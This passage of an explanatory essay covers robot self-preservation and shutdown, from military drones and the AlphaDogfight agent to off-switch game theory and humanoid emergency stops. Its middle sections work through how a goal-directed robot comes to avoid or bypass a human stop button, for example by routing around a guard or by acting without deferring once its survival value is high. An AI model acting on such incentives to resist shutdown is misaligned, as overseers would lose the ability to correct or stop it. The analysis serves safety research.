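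Arkin supported his case with a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it as those with low levels. The survey is good evidence that soldiers under stress break the rules, but it does not establish that fear for their own lives is the main cause. Arkin lists revenge, weak leadership, poor training and frustration among his explanations for war crimes, but not self-protection. He also wrote that abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones were well documented, although their operators may sit thousands of miles from the fighting.

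Removing personal danger isn't enough to make a robot show restraint. If it wrongly rates the driver as 99.5% likely to be a bomber, it will shoot even though it has no need to protect itself. The robot also has to recognise when it is unsure who it is looking at, and Arkin counted telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

### Cheap and one-way machines

Military planners also have a more practical reason to accept losing robots. They don't have to send a rescue mission for a crashed drone unless it carries something an enemy shouldn't have. When Iran shot down an American F-15E with two people aboard on the night of 2 April 2026, the US sent 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue them. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the episode to argue for sending robots to the most dangerous places and moving people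 back.

An attritable aircraft may return and fly again, but a one-way weapon destroys itself in use. One-way weapons are much older than robotics. Navies once loaded ships with gunpowder, set them alight and let them drift into enemy fleets. Such weapons are now used on a larger scale. In October 2025, according to CSIS, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides.

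Even a one-way drone has to survive until it reaches its target. Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, reported that a third of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October 2026. The figure does not distinguish drones that dodged from those that were too fast to catch, though speed is a likely explanation because they have jet engines. In either case, a designer may add protection to a machine that nobody expects to recover, because the attack depends on it surviving until impact.

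### Head-on shots in a simulated dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, demonstrated what a pilot with no life to lose might do. In the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams' AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset designed to give a pilot information matching the AI's. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulation and its practice opponents.

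The winning agent came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired its gun as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not face off directly. The rule prevents accidents, but distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Heron's agent shot down 213 computer opponents and lost 16 times. It then won all five fights against Banger, who never fired a shot.

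The Center for Public Integrity attributed these tactics to the absence of a self-preservation instinct, which is only partly right, because the agent did veer away. It had learned by trial and error, and an agent that collides or crashes doesn't win. It probably learned as much self-protection as the contest rewarded. Unless a simulation includes flying debris, for example, an agent trained in it isn't rewarded for keeping clear of an aircraft it has just destroyed.

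Better aim also explains some of the result. The fights with Banger allowed only the nose cannon, and a head-on pass leaves so little time to use it that even a human pilot with no fear of dying might miss. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Benjamin Bell, an engineer at Heron, said the agent controlled the aircraft smoothly and at a high enough rate to make such shots.

The agent lost about one aircraft for every 13 it shot down. An air force might welcome that rate for cheap uncrewed aircraft but refuse it for crewed ones. According to Janes, Heron already had a minor subcontract on Skyborg, an American programme for attritable drones, which are cheap enough to risk losing in combat. The strategist Peter Singer suggested also using AI pilots to draw enemy fire away from human ones.

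### Whether a robot may use force to save itself

An attack on an armed robot raises the legal question of whether it may use force to defend itself. In wartime, its owners may lawfully attack enemy fighters whether or not the robot is in danger, so they seldom need to invoke self-defence. The question matters more in peacetime, for example when a foreign patrol boat closes in on a drone, and for medical robots, which could use force only defensively.

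Under the US military's standing rules of engagement, a unit commander has a right and a duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. One can argue that a robot's owners may therefore use force to defend it even when it has no crew, because the right belongs to the commander and the robot is part of the unit. Losing the robot may also expose people to attack, for instance if it was watching for incoming missiles.

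Others argue that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and that it is hard to justify killing several people to save a machine. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, saying it was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Retaliating for a lost drone raises different legal questions from defending one under attack, but both involve weighing lives against equipment.

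A robot's legal status at sea is also uncertain. The Conversation notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) concludes that it is not yet clear whether uncrewed craft count as ships, and that they are unlikely to count as warships. The Pentagon called the glider that China took in 2016 a sovereign immune vessel, meaning one that other states may not seize. That claim is weaker if a glider isn't legally a vessel, and so is any argument that relies on it to justify defending a glider by force.

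The most detailed argument for letting a robot shoot concerns machines that carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers … carry small arms for self-defence?*, starts with the case against arming them. Human medics may carry light weapons because they aren't legally expected to sacrifice themselves when unlawfully attacked. A robot has no life to lose, so that reason doesn't apply.

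Retter answers that the robot's survival matters because of the people it could still rescue. The Geneva Convention protects medics even when they are not treating anyone, partly for the sake of future patients. The same reasoning could cover an empty robot on its way to a casualty. The robot's right to defend itself then depends on other people's interests. The case for it is strongest when a wounded soldier is on board, and weaker when the robot is empty and other rescuers are available.

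Retter would also restrict the robot heavily. It should have to be highly certain that an attack is unlawful, be able to communicate with the attackers, and have non-lethal options, with lethal force as a last resort. The high threshold is close to Arkin's argument, since a robot can wait for certainty when a medic might not be able to. Like a human medic, the robot would have to defend its patients even against its own side. It also couldn't use force to resist capture or an enemy inspection, so this right of self-defence would not help an owner who mainly wanted to keep the machine out of enemy hands.

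The Pentagon's guide, DSP-14, is stricter about who chooses the target. It was written to comply with Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and it says that autonomous systems should engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance. A robot that shot at whoever had just surprised it would violate this rule, even if a commander could lawfully have ordered the same shot.

### An order to stop under fire

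Suppose a valuable robot is crossing open ground when mortar shells begin to land, and it speeds up to reach a wall. Its operator sees children running across its path and orders it to stop. The robot stops at once under the engineers' ranking, and PSP-7 also puts people's safety ahead of the machine's. But designers who care most about survival may be tempted to let the robot finish its dash, or to make "stop" mean "reach cover, then stop". That would be sensible if the operator only wanted to end the mission, but here it could kill a child. Such a robot needs one command to break off and take cover, and another to halt immediately, even during an evasive manoeuvre.

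An enemy who can send a convincing stop order can halt the robot and capture it, along with any secrets it holds, so its owners will want it to check orders carefully. But stricter checks also make the robot more likely to reject a genuine order, perhaps because shellfire has damaged its radio.

The decision to stop a robot is easier when the robot is cheap. If it halts in the open and a shell destroys it, the commander has lost little, so its designers have less reason to make it delay stopping. A one-way drone is harder to stop safely because it has to come down somewhere, possibly with a live warhead. Large numbers add to the difficulty, since an operator may need to stop hundreds of drones at once.

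Leaving out self-protection does not make a robot obedient. If designers score a dogfighting agent only on the aircraft it shoots down, it may learn to pass within 100 feet of an opponent regardless of the damage it risks. Obeying an order to break off would still lower its score.

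## The theorists' position: any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

AI theorists expect that almost any machine that plans ahead to reach a goal, not just a dogfighting agent, will have a reason to avoid being stopped. Their standard example is a chess robot. At a conference in March 2008, Ronald Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro said in a reply, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that even a chess robot could be harmful. A robot that values only chess will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off.

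### From a goal to a reason for staying on

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument a more general form. A system whose goal extends some way into the future can often do more to achieve it if it is still running later, so it has a reason to stay on. Because this is true of a wide range of goals, many intelligent systems are likely to try to stay on, including ones that place no value on survival itself.

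Suppose the patrol robot scores 1 for finishing its round and 0 otherwise. One route passes the guard's office. The robot finishes this route 95% of the time if nobody stops it, but the guard presses the stop button on 20% of rounds, so its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Another route runs behind the warehouse, where nobody can stop the robot, but the ground is so rough that it finishes only 90% of the time. A planner given these figures will choose the route behind the warehouse. The robot has a higher risk of falling there but avoids the guard, even though its score includes no term for survival or the stop button.

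*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a shorter version from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The paper contrasts this with the view that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

The argument's proponents accept that some systems may not resist shutdown. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom wrote that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, systems would care "to some degree" about their survival. He also thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do so.

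Bostrom added that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body. If the patrol robot's program could continue the round in a spare machine, losing the first machine would hardly affect the goal. A change to the goal itself would matter more. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expected a chess robot to resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Such a robot would fail the test of corrigibility even if it accepted a brief shutdown.

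Omohundro also pointed out that the same reasoning applies to ordinary damage. A chess robot would have reason to harden its body and back up its data. Someone watching a robot dodge a falling crate could not tell whether its designers had written a rule for falling crates or its planner had calculated that being crushed would prevent it from completing its task.

### What the argument requires of a robot

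The argument applies only to a system that compares the later results of its possible actions and has a goal that a shutdown would interrupt. The system's model of the world must include the switch, or something reliably correlated with it, and the system must be able to affect whether a shutdown happens. Field robots meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Create 3's cliff reflex | Patrol robot's route planner | Flexible planner that knows about the button |
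|---|---|---|---|
| Compares later results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a goal that shutdown interrupts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the switch in its model | No | No | Yes |
| Can affect whether a stop happens | Yes, by moving | Yes, by its choice of route | Yes |

The reflex can move the robot away from a person's hand, but nothing in it links that movement to being stopped later. The same is true of PX4's flight home on a low battery.

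The route planner lacks only a link between its routes and the off switch. Its designers could create one by accident if they recorded where past patrols had ended early and added a penalty to those squares of the map. The robot would then start to avoid the squares outside the guard's office, without any concept of a guard or a button. Training could also create such a link, depending on the learning algorithm.

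A system that knows about the switch and has power over it still won't resist shutdown if something else in its goals outweighs the benefit of staying on. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) therefore treats self-preserving behaviour as a result of combining a goal with tools and awareness of the situation, and does not claim that every AI system will show it. Chin also explains that designers can't simply remove the underlying ability, because a useful robot has to persist through setbacks such as a fallen tree across its path. If the robot classes the guard's order as another setback, the same persistence will lead it to resist the order.

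### A game with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions that would give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or turn the robot off. The robot's score is the person's benefit.

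A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and its expected value is

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every case, so its average is at least as large as either of theirs. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad.

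Suppose the patrol robot proposes to cross a yard. Crossing has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −5, perhaps because a crew has just poured concrete there. The guard knows which is the case. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Deferring to the guard has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the guard stops the robot only when crossing is worth −5.

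This depends on the robot treating the guard's decision as evidence about *U*. If its designers model the button as a random event that shuts the robot down 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 5.5 = 3.85 and the robot will bypass the guard. A robot that is certain of *U* also learns nothing from the guard's decision. If it is sure that the crossing is worth +10, deferring to a perfect guard is worth the same as acting, and any chance of a mistaken press makes acting better.

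Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should leave robots uncertain about what people want. They also warned that too much uncertainty makes a robot produce less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They acknowledged that their result assumes the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, inspect the yard itself, and then decide.

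### Adding a value for survival

The robot in the original game places no value on staying on for its own sake, whereas engineers often give a robot's survival a value. The extension that follows is an illustration, not one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' results. Suppose the robot's score falls by *s* whenever it goes off, while the guard still decides by *U* alone. Deferring is then worth

$$E[\max(U,0)] - s\,P(U<0)$$

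Acting is still worth *E*[*U*]. The advantage of deferring over acting is therefore

$$P(U<0)\,\big(E[-U \mid U<0] - s\big)$$

The term *E*[−*U* | *U* < 0] is the average harm of the actions that the guard would stop. The robot prefers to defer rather than act only if this average exceeds *s*. In the yard the harm is always 5, so the robot's behaviour changes when *s* passes 5.

| Survival value *s* | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer to the guard | Robot's choice |
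|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7 | Defer |
| 3 | 5.5 | −3 | 6.1 | Defer |
| 6 | 5.5 | −6 | 5.2 | Act |

A moderate survival value does no harm here, because the robot with *s* = 3 still accepts the guard's decision, although its margin for doing so shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6. The robot with *s* = 6 crosses the yard without asking, which lowers the guard's expected benefit from 7 to 5.5.

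The chance of wet concrete affects how much the robot gains by bypassing the guard, but not whether it gains. With *s* = 6, it gains 0.3 points when that chance is 30% and 0.03 points when it is 3%. If interfering with the switch takes more effort than the gain is worth, the robot will leave the switch alone. The robot therefore has only a weak motive to interfere when stops are rare, and making the switch hard to reach may be enough to prevent it.

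The conflict also depends on the guard ignoring *s*. Suppose that a stop would do 6 points of damage and the guard knows to count it. The guard would then let the robot cross the wet concrete, since ruining the concrete does only 5 points of damage. Deferring would be worth 5.5, the same as acting, so the robot would gain nothing by bypassing the guard. In general, when both sides count the same *s*, deferring is worth *E*[max(*U*, −*s*)], which is never less than *E*[*U*]. The conflict arises when designers value the robot's survival more than the person holding the switch would. That could easily happen with a secret military drone, whose designers worry about capture while its operator worries about the people in front of it.

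### When the person makes mistakes

If the guard presses the wrong button with probability *e* and the robot places no value on survival, deferring is worth 7 − 8.5*e*, which beats acting as long as the guard errs less than about 18% of the time. With *s* = 3, deferring is worth 6.1 − 9.7*e*, and the limit falls to about 6%. A survival value too small to stop the robot from deferring to a perfect guard can therefore stop it from deferring to one who sometimes errs.

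Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, and found that the robot's incentive to defer depends on the balance between its uncertainty and the person's unreliability. Their extreme example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so they thought it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

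In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a series of orders rather than a single decision. Their robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate. They proved that when the person is not perfectly rational, an ideal version of this robot does better than one that always obeys, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

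The proof assumes that the robot has the right list of things the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some items from the list. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant items instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. A patrol robot whose designers left out noise, for example, would find no good reason for a guard's order to stop outside a row of houses at 3 a.m., and might treat the order as a mistake.

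Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot with a complete list almost always would have, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when items were missing and just as well when none were. The team advised aiming eventually for robots that judge which orders to follow, but for now making sure that robots err on the side of obedience. This advice matters more for stop orders than for the general orders they modelled, because wrongly ignoring a stop order can injure someone.

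### When the robot sees more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters about the action. But a robot with a laser scanner at the far end of a dark yard may know much that the guard in the office doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed that a robot with such private information can do better by sometimes bypassing the person, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot fully shares their interests.

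Their example involves an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

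If the assistant always asks first, a person on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and should refuse, while a person on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and should agree. The expected payoff is 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. At worst, old code wastes a little effort, and the person on version 1.0 no longer blocks it out of fear of a crash. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, and no other policy does as well.

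Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person sees everything it sees, and never needs to defer if it sees everything the person sees. Between these extremes, they found cases in which giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less, and others in which limited communication between the two has the same effect. Sending its guard a few more camera images therefore might not make a robot defer more, although it would lose nothing by leaving the final decision to a guard who received everything it observed.

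The model assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the two sides interact only once. It also maximises the average payoff, but the owner of a dangerous machine might accept a lower average in return for a robot that always asks.

### Does a goal really produce a drive to survive?

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Attempts to make the arguments precise have since produced results for and against them.

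In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected to the step from "survival would be useful" to "the system will pursue survival". Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The patrol robot example supports his objection. If the guard pressed the button on 2% of rounds instead of 20%, the route past the office would give a 93% chance of finishing, and the planner would choose it over the rough ground behind the warehouse, even though avoiding the guard would still be useful.

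Gallow then imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about how the world might go. He proved that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, because every set of desires that favours staying on has an equally probable mirror image that favours shutting down. Random desires do produce some biases, including one towards choices that leave more choices open later, but this bias doesn't always favour survival. If the safe option ends a game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to further choices for those who live, most of the available plans begin with roulette. A randomly chosen set of desires will therefore probably favour one of those plans.

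He conceded that in many decisions such an agent is more likely to preserve its desires than to change them. It may therefore resist being shut down so that its desires can be changed. For example, a robot might resist a technician who turns it off to install new goals, but not a guard who pauses it for the night.

Defenders of the instrumental argument can answer that nobody builds robots with random desires. Companies build them to finish patrols and deliver parcels, and shutdown usually interferes with these tasks. Gallow himself noted that training for a task makes a desire to perform it more likely, but he set the point aside. His theorem is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence alone leads to self-preservation, but weaker evidence against self-preservation in a machine built for a known task.

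The result also depends on what is assumed to be random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered a system that has learned to score well in training and then enters unfamiliar situations. They assumed that every scoring rule consistent with its training was equally likely. In a simple case, shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on gives access to nine others in which the system could remain indefinitely. If the states' scores are random and the system gives enough weight to long-run scores, shutdown is best only one time in ten. With more such states, shutdown is best even less often.

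Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejected their assumption that all those scoring rules are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't become likely to steal an albino snake just because albino snakes are new to them. He argued that AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, so one that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour an unfamiliar one.

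Thorstad made a related objection to the informal argument. A system may have several goals, such as completing its task and respecting people's wishes, and staying on may help with the task but conflict with the goals taken together. Proponents therefore have to say what else the system values and how much. He also asked for evidence that systems would resist shutdown in situations where carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. That is a reasonable demand of people who predict such a catastrophe, but a robot can be dangerous without causing one, for example if it ignores a stop order while driving towards a child.

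Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem is the most exact support for the theorists' position. Thornley considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make a press less likely. If the agent's preferences satisfy six assumptions, and it prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed to what it expects if the button is pressed, it will reliably act to prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

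Thorstad answered with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it once told to. A robot could have the same kind of conditional preference. A request to stop could also lead the robot to expect that carrying on may do harm, as in the off-switch game. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with their buttons. Thorstad replied that they would need such specific training only if they otherwise cared very little about what people want. Decision theory can't settle which of them is right about real machines, because that depends on what training produces. Experiments with robots run by language models offer some early evidence.

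Gallow and Thorstad both dispute the idea that any goal gives an agent a drive to survive. Their objections offer little reassurance to a designer who adds the drive deliberately. Thorstad's point about multiple goals supports the concern in this case, because the robot's survival value is one of the goals that proponents would have to weigh, and its designers have already chosen the weight. The robot with *s* = 6 bypasses its guard in the yard even if Gallow is right about random desires.

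## Whether a stopped robot is a safe robot

A walking robot that takes two more steps after someone presses its stop button may be resisting the order, or it may be steadying itself so that it doesn't fall on anyone. People who worry about robots avoiding shutdown have reason to distrust any delay between the order and the loss of power, because the delay could conceal disobedience. Engineers who build legged robots answer that cutting the power immediately can be the most dangerous response.

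In its explanation of DSP-8, the precept on abort functions, the US Department of Defense says systems should be able to "immediately cease the current function and make safe the system, if possible". Stopping a factory arm immediately usually also makes it safe, but the two requirements can conflict for a robot that has to balance.

### What happens when the power goes

When a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, brakes clamp its joints and the arm stays roughly where it was. It may still drop its load if the gripper needs power to hold on. A four-wheeled cart is also stable with its motors off.

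A humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, warned in a report on humanoid standards that such a robot is not necessarily safe even with every joint braked and powered off, because designers must assume that a locked pose is unstable. For a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy available in a fall is

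$$E = mgh = 70 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 620 \text{ joules}$$

The robot releases slightly less than this, since its centre of mass comes to rest a little above the floor. With its joints locked, it topples like a felled tree. If it is 1.8 metres tall and its weight is evenly spread, the top of its head reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.8} \approx 7.3 \text{ metres per second}$$

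or about 26 km/h. Crouching first until the centre of mass is at 0.4 metres would cut the available energy to about 275 joules, which is the physical case for a short delay.

Newer robots are heavier. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* cites a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the larger humanoids were approaching 200 pounds (91 kg). At the same height, that weight raises the energy to about 800 joules. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid, but this is limited reassurance while many of the machines work behind barriers.

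A multirotor drone has no wings to glide on, so it falls as soon as its motors stop. A 1.5 kg drone at a height of 50 metres has about 740 joules of potential energy, more than the 70 kg humanoid, though air resistance would absorb some of it. Once the drone is on the ground, its spinning propellers are the main danger, and cutting the motors is the right response.

### Spot's two stops

On Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, CUT shuts off power immediately, while SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot sit down first. CUT protects someone already in contact with the machine, such as a technician with a finger caught in a leg joint. It also works when the walking software has gone wrong. SETTLE_THEN_CUT protects anyone close enough for the robot to fall on, as well as the robot and whatever it is carrying. But it relies on the software to control the robot for a little longer, and Boston Dynamics' description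 gives no time limit for sitting down.

The better choice depends on where the robot is. If the patrol robot weighs 30 kg and its body drops 0.4 metres on level ground, the fall releases about 120 joules, which could hurt a foot but is unlikely to do much worse. On a staircase, the robot could tumble onto someone several steps below. A guard in an office may not know whether anyone is on the stairs or has a hand in the machinery, so it helps to have both stops within reach.

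A hard stop can also happen by accident. Boston Dynamics warns that changing the stop service's configuration while the motors are running cuts their power abruptly, so a programmer who meant only to change a setting could make the robot fall.

### The unfinished standard

No published international standard specifies how a balancing robot should stop in a workplace. BSI, the British standards body, gives the reasons in *ISO/NP 25785-1*, its notice of a proposal for such a standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

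The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, the international standards organisation ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timetable. That would put publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and voting. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

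It covers only workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, so the patrol robot in its fenced depot could qualify. It excludes flying robots, military robots, robots in homes, and robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely.

The Information reported that the work had exposed a rift among roboticists over how strict the rules should be. Novanta says the difficulty is avoiding requirements that are too prescriptive, and wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. For an emergency stop, a prescriptive rule might require power to be off within a certain number of seconds, while a rule about outcomes might require only that the robot reach a safe state. A rule about outcomes would allow better designs, but it could also let each manufacturer decide how long its robot may keep moving after an order to stop.

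Manufacturers already have considerable influence over the text. According to Tech Briefs (2025), the leaders of the American delegation came from Boston Dynamics, the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, and an automation trade association. They have the practical experience the committee needs, but also an interest in rules their robots can meet.

IEEE points out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. Cutting power to a humanoid in mid-stride could make it fall, but if it takes a step or swings its arms to keep its balance, it could hit someone. Read literally, the rule may leave the robot with no permissible way to stop.

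A gentle stop also depends on the robot's balance controller, whose reliability is especially hard to demonstrate. Engineers normally rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. That works well for a switch that cuts power, but a balance controller can fail on loose gravel even when every component is working. IEEE found no standard test for validating balance as a safety function.

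### Alternatives to an immediate power cut

IEEE outlines a scale of robot responses to an emergency stop, fault or loss of power. At the lowest level, the robot loses power. At the next, brakes absorb its energy. Above that, it curls up to shrink the area it could fall on, regardless of its surroundings. A more capable robot senses its surroundings, then plans and carries out a quick route to a safe state. It might have reserve power in its joints in case the main supply fails.

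At the top level, the robot always moves so that losing power would not endanger anyone nearby. For example, when a person approaches, it could plant both feet and lean slightly so that it would fall away from them. IEEE suggests keeping a clear zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed and direction. These precautions would make an immediate power cut much safer, so the robot would need little or no delay before shutdown. But they would constantly restrict what the robot could do, and a robot with people on every side has no safe direction to fall.

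Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, argued in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that robots should slow down, change route or pause as risk increases, so that full emergency stops become rarer. Bivans also wants to avoid lost working time, and his company has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems. His proposal makes sense for stops that a robot's own sensors trigger, because those often respond to a danger that is still some way off. But a person who presses a stop button has already decided that the robot should stop, and a robot that reassessed that decision could overrule someone who had seen something its sensors missed.

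Agility Robotics' experience with its humanoid, Digit, is the best practical evidence for a controlled stop. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that Digit originally had an external safety controller and would fall if communication with it failed. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 (controlled) stop, which also runs if Digit loses contact. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a separate button that halts all movement immediately.

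The company did not think these changes were enough to protect people working beside the robot, and it has kept its deployed humanoids behind barriers. At a trade show in 2025, its product chief, Melonee Wise, complained that the humanoid industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability".

### When the safe response does harm

How well a preset response works depends on how well its designers predicted the situation in which it will run. In one of the Pentagon guide's examples, the steering cable on an uncrewed boat snapped. The boat detected the failure and switched to its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. Stopping the engine would have left the boat adrift, but people could have approached it without dodging it.

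The guide also describes a drone that would fly out of range after losing its command link because nobody had programmed a return point. It contrasts this with a ground vehicle that drove back to a preset point at reduced speed, using rear sensors to avoid obstacles. Both machines kept moving without an operator, but the vehicle's designers had considered what it might meet on the way.

The most serious case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the taxi had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi should have stayed where it had stopped, although pulling out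 of traffic can be sensible after a minor collision. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

These cases support different remedies. Digit fell because it lost power too soon, while the boat and the robotaxi did harm or created a hazard because they kept moving. The robotaxi case also gives designers a reason to require stronger evidence before a machine starts moving again than before it slows down, since any motion after a collision could injure someone its sensors no longer detect.

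### Telling a protective delay from resistance

A delay in shutting down is a safety measure rather than resistance if its designers fixed it in advance, it has a time limit, it always ends with the power off, and a person can cut it short with a harder stop.

Fixing the response in advance prevents the robot from deciding at the time whether to comply. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that teams approve a robot's exits beforehand, withdraw its authorisation at random points during a task, and compare what it does with the plan. This could expose resistance that a single test would miss. If the patrol robot normally sits within two seconds but takes nine when it has almost finished its round, its goal may be affecting how it stops. Gill-Lakhowal also points out that an action can be safe but unauthorised. A robot that carefully finishes delivering a parcel after an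 order to stop has disobeyed, even though it has endangered nobody.

A rough calculation helps to set the time limit. Let *b* be the probability that someone is close enough for the robot to fall on, and *a* the probability that someone is trapped in its moving parts. Let *c* be the harm that each further second of movement does to a trapped person, as a fraction of the harm done by a fall. If sitting down prevents the fall completely, a delay of *T* seconds reduces the expected harm only when

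$$b > a\,c\,T, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad T < \frac{b}{ac}$$

With invented values of *b* = 20%, *a* = 10% and *c* = 0.5, the limit is 4 seconds. Adding a separate hard stop for people who are trapped might reduce *a* to 2% for the gentle stop, which would raise the limit to 20 seconds. A gentle stop is therefore easier to justify when the robot also has a hard one.

The requirement to end with the power off is the most contentious of the four, because Ding and colleagues define a humanoid's safe state as balanced standing with the motors running. Standing is reasonable for a pause while someone walks past, but as the final response to a shutdown order, it leaves the robot dependent on the software that the person may be trying to stop.

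| Case | Fixed in advance | Time limit | Ends with power off | Harder stop available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot's SETTLE_THEN_CUT | Yes | None stated | Yes, if it manages to sit | Yes, CUT |
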